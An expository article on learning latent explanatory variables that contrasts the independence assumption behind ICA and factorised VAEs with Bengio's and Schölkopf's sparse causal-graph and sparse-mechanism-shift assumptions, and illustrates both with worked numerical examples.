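# Independent variables or sparse causal graphs: two assumptions for discovering explanatory variables

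## What it means to discover explanatory variables

Explanatory variables are quantities that we don't observe directly but that account for what we do observe. Statisticians call them latent variables. A photograph of a room consists of millions of pixel values, but a viewer can explain those values with a few facts, such as the size of the table and the positions of the lamp and camera. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives an example from biology, in which the observations are the activity levels of individual genes in a cell and the latent variables are the biological processes that change the activity of whole groups of genes together.

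Machine learning researchers want programs that find explanatory variables without a person naming them first. Raw data alone never determine which variables are the right ones, so the designers of such a program have to assume something about the variables it should find. Independent component analysis assumes that they are statistically independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors have argued for assuming instead that the variables can depend on one another but have few direct links, and that changes in the world start at few of them.

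### Why data alone do not settle the answer

In the standard set-up, x is the observation, z = (z₁, …, zₙ) are the hidden variables, and x = g(z). The mixing function g represents the whole process by which the hidden variables produce the observation, including, for example, the optics of a camera. Both g and z are unknown.

Suppose two people speak, and z₁ and z₂ are their voice signals. One microphone records the sum, x₁ = z₁ + z₂, and another, wired differently, records the difference, x₂ = z₁ − z₂. An analyst who has only the recordings could propose this explanation, or could propose that no mixing took place and the sources were x₁ and x₂ themselves, since both explanations reproduce the recordings exactly.

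Moran and Aragam state the problem in general form. For any invertible function m, g(z) = g(m⁻¹(m(z))), so the variables m(z) with the mixing function g∘m⁻¹ produce the same observations as z with g. There are infinitely many choices of m, and a larger data set excludes none of them. Restrictions on g or on the distribution of z can exclude them, as can data from several different situations.

In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) define a model as identifiable if no two different settings of its parameters give the same distribution of observations. They illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, a long enough run of tosses reveals it, so the model is identifiable. If instead a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,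 and prints "heads" whenever the number is above zero, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish them. A better estimation method would not help, because the problem is in the model itself.

Hyvärinen and colleagues think it is futile to interpret the quantities in a model that is not identifiable. Such a model may still be useful. As Moran and Aragam note, an image generator only has to match the distribution of real images, and any of the rival pairs of g and z matches it equally well. Realistic images are therefore no evidence that the generator's internal variables are the right ones.

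Researchers cannot expect hidden variables to be strictly unique, so they accept uniqueness up to harmless changes. The order of the variables is arbitrary. So are their units, because g can halve a hidden variable that has been doubled, leaving the observations unchanged. When g may be nonlinear, observations alone also cannot rule out that a variable has been stretched in one range and squeezed in another. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on causal processes that change over time, states this limit explicitly. For variables with a few discrete values, the equivalent change is relabeling the values, as *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) shows for one class of models.

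Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write the usual target as ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)), where ẑⱼ is a learned coordinate, π reorders the true variables, and ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single number. Each learned coordinate therefore tracks exactly one true variable. Moran and Aragam call such a representation disentangled. Older papers often used the word for a representation with independent coordinates, which is a different property. The sum and difference of two voices are not disentangled in Moran and Aragam's sense, because each depends on both voices. Li, Sun and colleagues also describe a weaker and often more realistic target, in which the program only has to recover groups of variables. For example, it might recover an object's position as a block of three coordinates without separating height from depth.

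How much these ambiguities matter depends on what the variables are used for. A stretched coordinate for size still represents only size, but we can't use it to tell whether one table is twice as big as another.

### Marginal and conditional independence

Two variables a and b are marginally independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions, P(a, b) = P(a)P(b), with nothing else held fixed. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives tables and chairs as an example of concepts that are clearly not independent. In an illustration with invented numbers, a room has a table with probability 0.3, and it has a chair with probability 0.8 if there is a table and 0.1 if there is not. The overall probability of a chair is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

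| Contents of the room | Actual probability | Probability under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Table and chair | 0.24 | 0.093 |
| Table only | 0.06 | 0.207 |
| Chair only | 0.07 | 0.217 |
| Neither | 0.63 | 0.483 |

Mutual information measures how strong the dependence is. The uncertainty about the chair is 0.89 bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a table reduces this to 0.54 bits on average, so the two variables share about 0.35 bits. The measure is symmetric, so the chair carries as much information about the table. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys a laptop and a laptop rucksack. Each purchase reduces the uncertainty about the other by the same amount, so mutual information doesn't show which purchase caused the other.

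Two variables a and b are conditionally independent given c if they are independent once the value of c is fixed: P(a, b | c) = P(a | c)P(b | c) for every value of c. Here, c could be the type of room. Suppose one room in three is a dining room. A dining room has a table with probability 0.9 and, whether or not it has a table, a chair with probability 0.8. Other rooms never have a table, and they have a chair with probability 0.065. These figures reproduce all four actual probabilities exactly. For example, the probability of finding both is 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.24. Once the room type is known, the presence of a table no longer changes the probability of a chair, so the room type accounts for the whole 0.35 bits.

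### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that behind every statistical dependence there is a causal one. In Schölkopf and colleagues' version, two dependent variables always have a common cause, possibly one of the two variables, that makes them independent once its value is fixed. The dependence between tables and chairs therefore has three possible explanations. Tables may lead people to bring in chairs, chairs may lead people to bring in tables, or the type of room may lead to both. We cannot tell from the frequencies which explanation is right, because all three can fit them. The explanation that starts from chairs fits them with different probabilities, with a chair present in 31 per cent of rooms and a table in 77 per cent of the rooms with a chair and 9 per cent of the rest.

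A causal graph is a drawing of one such account, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, reproduce a three-variable example from work by Yang and colleagues, in which pictures show a light, a swinging pendulum and a shadow. The position of the light, L, and the angle of the pendulum, A, together determine the position and length of the shadow, S. The graph has one arrow from L to S and one from A to S, and the equations are:

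L = u_L
A = u_A
S = f(L, A, u_S)

Each line is a mechanism, the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes and its own noise. The noise variables, written u, account for whatever the direct causes don't determine, such as bumps in the surface on which the shadow falls, and are assumed to be independent of one another. L and A have no causes in the graph, so only noise determines them. The joint distribution is therefore P(L)P(A)P(S | L, A).

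In this model, L and A are marginally independent. They are generally dependent among pictures that show the same shadow, because knowing where the light is then narrows down the angle of the pendulum. So fixing a variable can also create a dependence, not only remove one as in the dining room example.

An intervention is a change to a mechanism from outside. A perfect (or hard) intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. For example, painting a dark patch on the floor in place of the shadow replaces the third equation with S = s*, a constant, so moving the light no longer changes S. A soft intervention keeps the causes but changes the rule, as when tilting the floor makes the same light and angle cast a longer shadow. Neither intervention affects the equations for L and A. Grabbing the pendulum replaces only the equation for A, but the values of both A and S change because the shadow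 depends on the pendulum's angle.

The grabbed pendulum also illustrates the difference between independent mechanisms and independent variables, which are often confused. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one leaves the others as they are and that knowing one gives no information about the others. This assumption is about rules, so the variables themselves can still be strongly dependent. A and S are dependent in almost any set of pendulum pictures, however separate their mechanisms are.

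Interventions can show whether tables cause chairs, chairs cause tables, or the type of room explains both, which the frequencies alone could not. If we put tables into randomly chosen rooms, the share with a chair will rise to 80 per cent if tables cause chairs, but stay at 31 per cent under the other two explanations. We can tell those two apart by putting chairs into randomly chosen rooms. The share with a table will rise to 77 per cent if chairs cause tables, but stay at 30 per cent if the type of room explains both.

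### The two rival assumptions

The independence assumption is that the explanatory variables are marginally independent, so P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ). Under the sparsity assumption, the variables may depend on one another, but each has few direct links to the others, and moving from one situation to another changes only one or a few mechanisms.

Schölkopf and colleagues treat independence as the special case in which the causal graph has no arrows. Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, consider that case too narrow because it excludes almost every causal system of interest before anyone looks at the data.

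The choice of assumption affects whether a machine's variables can match human concepts. If rooms are as described above, no program whose outputs are independent across rooms can have one output for the table and another for the chair, because the two share 0.35 bits of information. It has to return some other pair of variables, which people may have no words for. Schölkopf and colleagues raise the same worry about a fork and a knife, which often appear together but which a user may well want to separate.

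An assumption weaker than independence allows more distributions of z, but it also rules out fewer of the rival pairs of g and z. The missing constraint then has to come from elsewhere, often from data on interventions or several environments.

Getting the variables wrong can have practical consequences. Li, Pan and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical study of epilepsy in which sleep affects how well a drug works, the drug affects seizures, and clinicians see only recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The clinicians want to generate realistic recordings to learn what different drugs do. If the program's coordinate for the drug also carries information about sleep, the artificial recordings will differ partly because of sleep, and the clinicians may attribute the difference to the drug.

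Identifiability would prevent that error, but it does not guarantee that a recovered variable means anything to a person. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. Its factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. Even an ordinary concept like "size" can refer to physical size, file size or population size, and the mathematics does not determine which one a user means. Researchers who need variables to match human concepts therefore often add labels or other annotations to the data.

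## The view that explanatory variables are statistically independent

The idea that a good description of the world uses independent variables grew partly out of research on the senses. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the physiologist Horace Barlow suggested that nerve cells reduce redundancy in the signals that travel from the eyes and ears into the brain. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. A newspaper does something similar when it leaves out what its readers already know, such as that the sun set last night.

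Barlow's simplest example has two nerve fibres, A and B, that enter a relay, and two, X and Y, that leave it. In any short interval a fibre either fires or stays silent. The relay saves impulses by giving the commonest input the output in which neither fibre fires, and the rarest input the output in which both do. In Barlow's case both inputs are infrequent and B hardly ever fires without A. The probabilities here are invented:

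| Input | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 0.80 | Neither fires |
| A only | 0.10 | X only |
| A and B | 0.09 | Y only |
| B only | 0.01 | X and Y |

The inputs are strongly dependent. They fire together with probability 0.09, while independence would give 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.019. The outputs fire together with probability 0.01, close to the 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.011 that independence would give. The new code therefore makes the two fibres almost independent, and cuts the average number of impulses from 0.29 to 0.21. It loses no information, because each output pattern stands for exactly one input pattern. X now fires exactly when A and B differ, which neither input fibre signals alone.

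An animal could use such a code for learning. To tell whether an event predicts food, it has to know how often the event happens overall. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) points out that when variables are independent, the probability of any logical combination of them can be calculated from their separate probabilities. For 20 binary variables, that takes 20 numbers, whereas a full table of their joint distribution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575. *Unsupervised Learning* (Barlow, 1989) concludes that a learner whose variables are independent can form associations with combinations of them as well as with single variables.

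Barlow later gave up part of the original hypothesis. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, but the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons. Capacity therefore grows between the nerves and the cortex, but information cannot, so redundancy must rise. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow concluded that the early work had overemphasized compression but was right that animals need to discover which signals go together. This counts against economy as an explanation of how the brain works. Meanwhile, engineers had found a different use for independence.

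### Mixed voices and the unknown rotation

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, introduce the method with two voices and two microphones, as in the earlier example, but each recording can be any weighted sum of the voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The weights depend on the distances between speakers and microphones. In matrix form, the recordings are x = As, where s contains the hidden variables (the sources, written z in the general set-up) and the matrix A is the mixing function. The basic version of linear independent component analysis (ICA) has as many recordings as sources, no noise and an invertible A. If we knew A, we could invert it to compute the voices. ICA has to estimate both A and s from x alone, by assuming that the sources are independent.

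Correlations give us some of the information we need to recover the sources. After subtracting the average from each recording, we can always find a linear transformation, called whitening, that makes the recordings uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. If the covariance matrix of x is EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix D contains its eigenvalues, the whitened data are ED^(−1/2)Eᵀx. Since the scale of the sources is arbitrary, we can also give each source a variance of one. The matrix that connects the sources to the whitened data is then orthogonal, so it can only rotate or reflect the data.

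Whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2. For two voices, it leaves one unknown angle instead of four unknown weights. We cannot find this angle from covariances, because the data stay white under any rotation. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) likewise notes that the covariance determines A only up to an unknown orthogonal matrix.

If the sources have Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, nothing else in the data reveals the angle either. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with zero mean and unit variance is

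p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2).

The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the data is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, and the rotated outputs are also independent. Two independent sources with uniform distributions instead fill a square, and a tilted square looks different from an upright one.

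### Comon's theorem

*On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) reports that researchers had working separation methods from 1985 but little idea why they worked. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) supplied the theory, and defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that makes the outputs as independent as possible. Suppose the observations are x = As, where A is invertible and the sources s are mutually independent, with at most one of them Gaussian. Then any linear transformation of x with mutually independent outputs returns the original sources, up to order and scale (including sign).

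For two sources the proof is short. It uses the characteristic function of a variable u, which is the average of e^(iωu) over the distribution of u and determines that distribution completely. Let K₁ and K₂ be the logarithms of the characteristic functions of the two sources. Suppose that after whitening we choose a rotation that is wrong by an angle θ, so that the outputs are

y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ
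y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Because the sources are independent, the logarithm of the joint characteristic function of the outputs is a sum:

K(ω₁, ω₂) = K₁(u) + K₂(v), with u = ω₁ cos θ − ω₂ sin θ and v = ω₁ sin θ + ω₂ cos θ.

The outputs are independent only if K splits into one part that contains ω₁ alone and another that contains ω₂ alone. In that case its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere:

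sin θ cos θ [K₂″(v) − K₁″(u)] = 0.

This condition holds if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case the outputs are the sources themselves, possibly with their order or signs changed. For any other angle, K₁″(u) must equal K₂″(v) for all u and v. Since u and v can vary separately, both derivatives must be constant, so K₁ and K₂ are quadratic. Among non-constant variables, only Gaussian ones have a quadratic K. A wrong rotation can therefore give independent outputs only if both sources are Gaussian. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* uses the same test of second derivatives to prove the result directly for any number of sources.

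Comon relied on a result that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich published separately in 1953. They showed that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one output. If there is one Gaussian source, it must appear in the remaining output, but two Gaussian sources stay mixed with each other.

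The theorem is the best argument for the independence assumption because it shows that unlabelled observations from a single situation are enough to select one answer from infinitely many, as long as the mixing is linear. The condition on the sources is also easy to state, unlike those of some alternatives. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies sources for which knowing the value of one doesn't change the average of another, a weaker property than independence. Under that assumption, non-Gaussian sources no longer guarantee a unique answer, and the extra conditions are more complicated.

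### Finding the rotation

If two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, are uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, each has a variance of one. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the mixtures x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2. Apart from scale and sign, these are the sum and difference that the two microphones recorded in the example of the two rival explanations. The mixtures are uncorrelated, so whitening changes nothing. But they are not independent, because x₁ reaches its maximum of √6 only when both sources are at their maximum, which makes x₂ zero.

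Excess kurtosis measures how far a distribution is from Gaussian. For a variable y with zero mean and unit variance, it is E{y⁴} − 3, where E is the average. It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions and positive for those with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Each uniform source has E{s⁴} = 1.8, so its excess kurtosis is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2.

Hyvärinen and Oja give two rules for computing the value after mixing. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a constant a multiplies its kurtosis by a⁴. In each mixture both sources have a weight of 1/√2 (apart from sign), and (1/√2)⁴ = 1/4, so the excess kurtosis is

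¼ × (−1.2) + ¼ × (−1.2) = −0.6.

By this measure, the mixtures are half as far from Gaussian as the sources. This fits the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. For an error of θ degrees, the kurtosis is −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1.05 at 15 degrees and −0.75 at 30 degrees. An analyst who rotates the data until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible will therefore recover the sources.

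FastICA is an algorithm that makes this search efficient. It starts from whitened data and a random direction w of length one, and treats wᵀx as its first guess at a source. It then computes

w⁺ = E{x g(wᵀx)} − E{g′(wᵀx)}w,

where g is a nonlinear function and the averages are over the data, rescales w⁺ to length one, and repeats the step until the direction stops changing. The choice g(u) = u³ corresponds to kurtosis. With that choice and enough data, each step in the example cubes the weights of the two sources, apart from a common factor, so the larger weight quickly dominates. A direction that starts 30 degrees from the first source is 10.9 degrees away after one step, 0.4 degrees after two, and less than a ten-thousandth of a degree after three. A start at exactly 45 degrees would stay there, because the two weights are equal, but a random start almost never lands on it.

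To find further sources, FastICA runs again and, after every step, subtracts the components of w along the directions already found. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few extreme observations can dominate an estimate of kurtosis, so they recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as g(u) = tanh(u).

Searching for non-Gaussian outputs is closely linked to searching for independent ones. A variable's negentropy, another measure of its distance from a Gaussian, is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the entropy of the variable. Hyvärinen and Oja show that for uncorrelated outputs of unit variance, the mutual information between the outputs equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Raising that sum therefore lowers the mutual information by the same amount. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* extends the connection to correlated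 outputs, for which the mutual information has one term for correlation and another for non-Gaussianity.

### Speech and brain recordings

Bell and Sejnowski, in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, measured how well the assumption works on speech. They took three-second segments of five speech recordings from three people and mixed them on a computer with random weights between 0.2 and 4. Each mixture sounded like babble. They trained a one-layer neural network to maximise the joint entropy of its outputs. Joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies minus the mutual information, so with a suitable output function, maximising it drives the outputs towards independence.

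After about 500,000 training samples, an average of 95 per cent of each output came from a single recording, and the remaining interference was inaudible. In the first output, for example, one recording had a weight of 4.09 and no other had more than 0.13, ignoring signs. Bell and Sejnowski (1995), in *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*, report separating mixtures of up to ten speakers.

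This is strong evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the experimenters could check its output against the original recordings. The computer mixing satisfied x = As exactly. In a real room, a voice reaches the microphones at different times and echoes off the walls. Bell and Sejnowski note that their mixtures are not equivalent to what microphones around a room would pick up.

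Brain recordings are a more realistic test. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, but blinks, muscles and the heart add disturbances that are sometimes larger than the brain's signal. Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment by Vigário and colleagues with 122 MEG channels, which followed similar work on electrical recordings (EEG). The researchers deliberately created disturbances by asking a volunteer to blink, move the eyes sideways and bite hard for up to 20 seconds, and by placing a digital watch a metre from the sensors.

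FastICA returned separate components for the blinks, eye movements, heartbeat and watch, two for the biting muscles, and one for a noisy sensor. An investigator can remove these components and keep the rest. The team had also recorded the eyes and heart directly and kept those recordings out of the analysis, so they could compare them with the components. Hyvärinen and Oja give no numerical score for the separation, so this is weaker evidence than the speech result, although the data are real.

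The experiment also illustrates the physical argument for independence. Vigário and colleagues reasoned that the brain, the eye muscles and a watch are separate systems, so their signals should be statistically independent. This is plausible for the watch, which runs regardless of what the volunteer is thinking, but less so for blinks. If a person tends to blink when a picture appears, the blinks and the brain's response to the picture will be dependent, even though different organs produce them. Hyvärinen and Oja say that independence need not hold exactly in practice, so a modest dependence may do little harm.

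The physical argument is weaker still when nobody can identify separate sources. Kiviluoto and Oja applied FastICA to 140 weeks of cash flow from 40 stores in one retail chain and kept five components. Two followed sudden changes such as those at Christmas and another followed the seasons, but the researchers could only guess that the last one reflected the chain's position against its competitors. FastICA returns the least Gaussian directions in the data whether or not independent sources exist, so finding interpretable components does not by itself confirm that the explanatory variables are independent.

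### Factorised priors and total correlation

Deep learning researchers kept the assumption of independence but replaced the matrix A with a neural network, so the mixing could be nonlinear. Many build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which turns an observation x into a distribution q(z|x) over possible codes z, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a distribution p(x|z) over observations. The designer also chooses a prior p(z), the distribution that the codes should follow overall. This is usually a standard Gaussian, which is factorised, meaning that its coordinates are independent.

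The β-VAE, which Wang and colleagues describe along with its relatives, learns by maximising

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term averages over codes from the encoder and is large when the decoder can reconstruct x from its code. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. The second term therefore pulls the distribution of codes towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent, and β sets how strongly it does so. With β = 1, the objective is that of the ordinary VAE.

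Chen and colleagues, who developed the β-TCVAE, showed what the second term contains. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole data set. With a factorised prior, the average of the KL term over the data is

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The first term, I(x; z), is the information the code carries about the observation. The middle term, the total correlation, measures how far the coordinates are from marginal independence. For two variables it equals their mutual information, so in the earlier example a code with one coordinate for tables and one for chairs would have a total correlation of 0.35 bits. The last term measures how far the distribution of each coordinate on its own is from its prior.

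The methods differ in how much weight they give to each penalty:

| Method | Information about x | Total correlation | Distance of each coordinate from its prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

Wang and colleagues report that the ordinary VAE can separate factors in simple data sets, such as handwritten digits, but does poorly on more complex ones, such as photographs of celebrities. In the β-VAE experiments, larger values of β gave more disentangled codes but worse reconstructions. This is because, as the table shows, raising β increases the penalties on both dependence and keeping information about the image. FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE avoid the second effect by increasing only the penalty on total correlation.

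Comon's theorem covers only linear mixing, so its guarantee does not apply to any of these methods. The standard prior is also Gaussian, so rotating the codes does not change it. Any success the methods have must therefore come partly from something other than the independence assumption, such as the networks' structure or how they learn.

### Simplicity and free recombination

Assuming independence also requires little of the designer, who has to choose the number of variables but doesn't need to specify a causal graph, label the data or record interventions. The designer then has a single quantity to minimise, total correlation.

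Independent factors are also attractive because they can recombine freely. Wang and colleagues use the example of Shape3D, a set of artificial images of an object in a room. The images vary in six factors: the size, shape and colour of the object, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle. If each factor had ten possible values, a program that had learned those 60 values could describe a million scenes, including many it had never seen. It could also create new scenes by sampling a value for each factor separately.

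Drawing values separately gives realistic results only if the factors are also independent in the world. If a program generated the rooms in the earlier example this way, far too many would have a table but no chair. A defender of independence could reply that such rooms are possible, and that a good representation should be able to describe them. This is a fair point, but it only requires variables that someone could change one at a time. Tables and chairs meet that requirement however often they occur together, since we can carry a chair out of a dining room and leave the table.

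## The view that explanatory variables have few direct links and change a few at a time

A learner that keeps "table" and "chair" as separate variables can't assume that they are independent, so it needs another assumption to narrow down the choice of variables. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, bases one on how people think and talk. A conscious thought or a sentence contains only a handful of concepts, yet a sentence can be very likely to be true. Bengio proposes looking for variables that make such statements possible.

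The idea draws on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel in the brain, and attention selects a few pieces of information for working memory, which makes them available to all the processes. Bengio uses "conscious" only for what people can report in words, not for subjective experience. In his design, one neural network turns observations into a large unconscious state, and an attention mechanism picks out a few elements of it as the conscious state. Another network can then check whether the statement these elements form fits later observations. For example, a person can often predict whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table, but not where each block will land, let alone the value of every pixel.

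The first version of *The Consciousness Prior*, from September 2017, required only that the selected elements form a statement that is true, highly probable or useful for decisions. In the December 2019 revision, Bengio turned this into the assumption that the joint distribution of the variables has a sparse factor graph. Goyal and Bengio adopt the assumption in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* and add others about causes and changes. *The Consciousness Prior* contains no experiments and does not settle how to train the attention mechanism. A mechanism rewarded only for accurate predictions would always choose pairs of variables in which one trivially predicts the other.

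### A factor graph for four concepts

A factor graph represents a joint distribution as a product of functions, each of which depends on only some of the variables:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = (1/Z) ∏ⱼ fⱼ(Sⱼ).

Here, Sⱼ is the set of variables in the factor fⱼ, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A factor gives high scores to compatible combinations of values. In a drawing of the graph, variables and factors are two kinds of node, and a line connects each factor to every variable in it.

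Take four yes-or-no variables: whether a room is a dining room (R), and whether it contains a table (T), a chair (C) and a fork (F). Suppose three rules relate them:

P(R, T, C, F) = (1/Z) f₁(R, T) f₂(R, C) f₃(T, F).

Suppose each factor is 4 when its two variables have the same value and 1 when they differ. The scores of the 16 possible combinations then add up to Z = 250. A dining room with a table, a chair and a fork has probability 4 × 4 × 4/250 = 0.256. The same room without the fork has probability 4 × 4 × 1/250 = 0.064.

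The table and the chair share no factor, but they are dependent because each shares one with the room type. A chair appears in half of all rooms but in 68 per cent of rooms with a table. The dependence disappears once the room type is fixed. More generally, any two variables that share no factor are independent once all the others are fixed, so missing links in a graph imply conditional independences.

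Under the independence assumption, every factor contains a single variable. At the other extreme, one factor containing all the variables can represent any distribution, so a factor graph restricts the distribution only if its factors are small. The distribution of 20 binary variables takes 20 numbers to specify if they are independent and 1,048,575 if nothing is known about them. If 19 two-variable factors are enough to connect them, the factors have 76 entries in total.

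Bengio also assumes that most factors are strong, meaning that some of their variables can be used to predict the others confidently. Bengio reasons that a weak rule would not be worth including in the graph. In the example, a room with a table has a fork with probability 0.8. If the factor f₃ were 999 instead of 4 when its variables agree, the probability would be 0.999.

### Three kinds of sparsity

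The phrase "few direct links" can cover several claims, and discussions of sparsity often run them together. One is that rules are small, so that each involves few variables. Another is that each variable takes part in few rules. A further claim is that each change in the world alters few mechanisms. Any of them can fail while the others hold:

| Claim | A case in which only this claim fails |
|---|---|
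| Each rule involves few variables | An election, in which one rule links 1,000 votes to the result |
| Each variable takes part in few rules | The Sun and its eight planets, in which every pair attracts each other, making 36 rules of two bodies each |
| Each change alters few mechanisms | An electrical network with few connections, in which a cold night alters every component |

Bengio's definition of a sparse factor graph requires every set Sⱼ to be small, but explicitly allows a variable to take part in many factors. For each variable to have few direct links, the factors must be small and each variable must take part in only a few of them. Similarly, every variable in a causal graph may have only two or three direct causes while one of those causes, such as the season, affects thousands of other variables.

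Goyal and Bengio treat the sparsity of changes as a separate but related property. In the talk abstract *Priors for Semantic Variables*, Bengio (2020) likewise notes that the assumptions are not only about the joint distribution. A factor graph describes a single distribution, so it can't by itself describe how that distribution changes.

### Independent mechanisms

The claim that explanatory variables change a few at a time rests on the principle of independent mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. They measure this information by the length of descriptions, because ordinary mutual information applies only to random quantities and a mechanism can be a fixed rule, such as the geometry of shadows. Two mechanisms written as strings of bits are independent if compressing the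 strings together as far as possible saves no space over compressing them separately.

Human vision seems to rely on a similar assumption, that an object's shape is unrelated to where the viewer stands. When we walk around a chair, our viewpoint changes while the chair and the lighting stay the same, which lets us work out the chair's three-dimensional shape. Some optical illusions break the assumption by placing the viewer at the one point from which unrelated parts line up.

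Variables can be strongly dependent even when their mechanisms are independent, as in the earlier example of the pendulum and its shadow, because each noise variable affects every variable downstream of it in the causal graph.

### Sparse changes

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the next step with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature in the same way in both countries, but the stations' altitudes are distributed differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 per cent of Austrian stations and 60 per cent of Swiss ones are high up, and that in both countries 90 per cent of high stations and 20 per cent of low ones are cold.

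| Probability | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cold, if high | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cold, if low | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cold | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| High, if cold | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| High, if warm | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The first three rows describe the stations from cause to effect, and the last three from effect to cause. Either set of three numbers determines the joint distribution, so data from Austria alone give no reason to prefer one. But only one number in the causal description changes between the countries, while all three change in the other description.

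Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from such cases. Under this hypothesis, small changes in a distribution tend to be "sparse or local" when described causally, and so should usually not affect all mechanisms at once. This is a weak claim if read literally, because a change to nine out of ten mechanisms would satisfy it. Goyal and Bengio make the stronger claim that most changes start at only one or a few variables or mechanisms.

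Schölkopf and colleagues present the hypothesis as a consequence of independent mechanisms, but it also requires that mechanisms rarely change. Independence means only that a mechanism can change without the others, so it allows many to change at once. If each of ten independent mechanisms has a 5 per cent chance of changing between two situations, the average number of changes is 0.5, but if the chance is 90 per cent, the average is nine.

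Goyal and Bengio argue that a deliberate action can directly affect only a few high-level variables because it happens at a particular place and time. Its other effects follow from changes in those variables. For example, locking a door in a labyrinth directly changes one variable, even if the best route to the exit is now completely different. This reasoning doesn't cover other changes they mention, such as those a person encounters after moving to another country.

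Whether a change is sparse also depends on the variables we use to describe it. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a finger moves and a cube falls as a result. The change starts at one variable if we describe the scene by the positions of the finger and the cube, but it alters many values at once if we describe the scene by pixels. A change in the lighting may alter every pixel. The hypothesis could therefore help a learner discover variables, because the learner can compare several situations and look for a representation in which the differences between them are sparse.

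### What short sentences show

Goyal and Bengio start by assuming that people can name most of the variables they handle consciously. They accept that much human knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to put into words, and they would leave it to a separate part of the learner. They also suggest that nameable variables are often causal, since words commonly refer to agents, objects and actions. But they point out that we can also name pixels and L-shaped edges, so having a name does not by itself make something a high-level variable.

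Their main example of a sparse rule is "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which involves very few variables but still makes a strong prediction. They find this surprising because they think it is very difficult to find such rules for pixels, such as one that predicts a pixel from three others.

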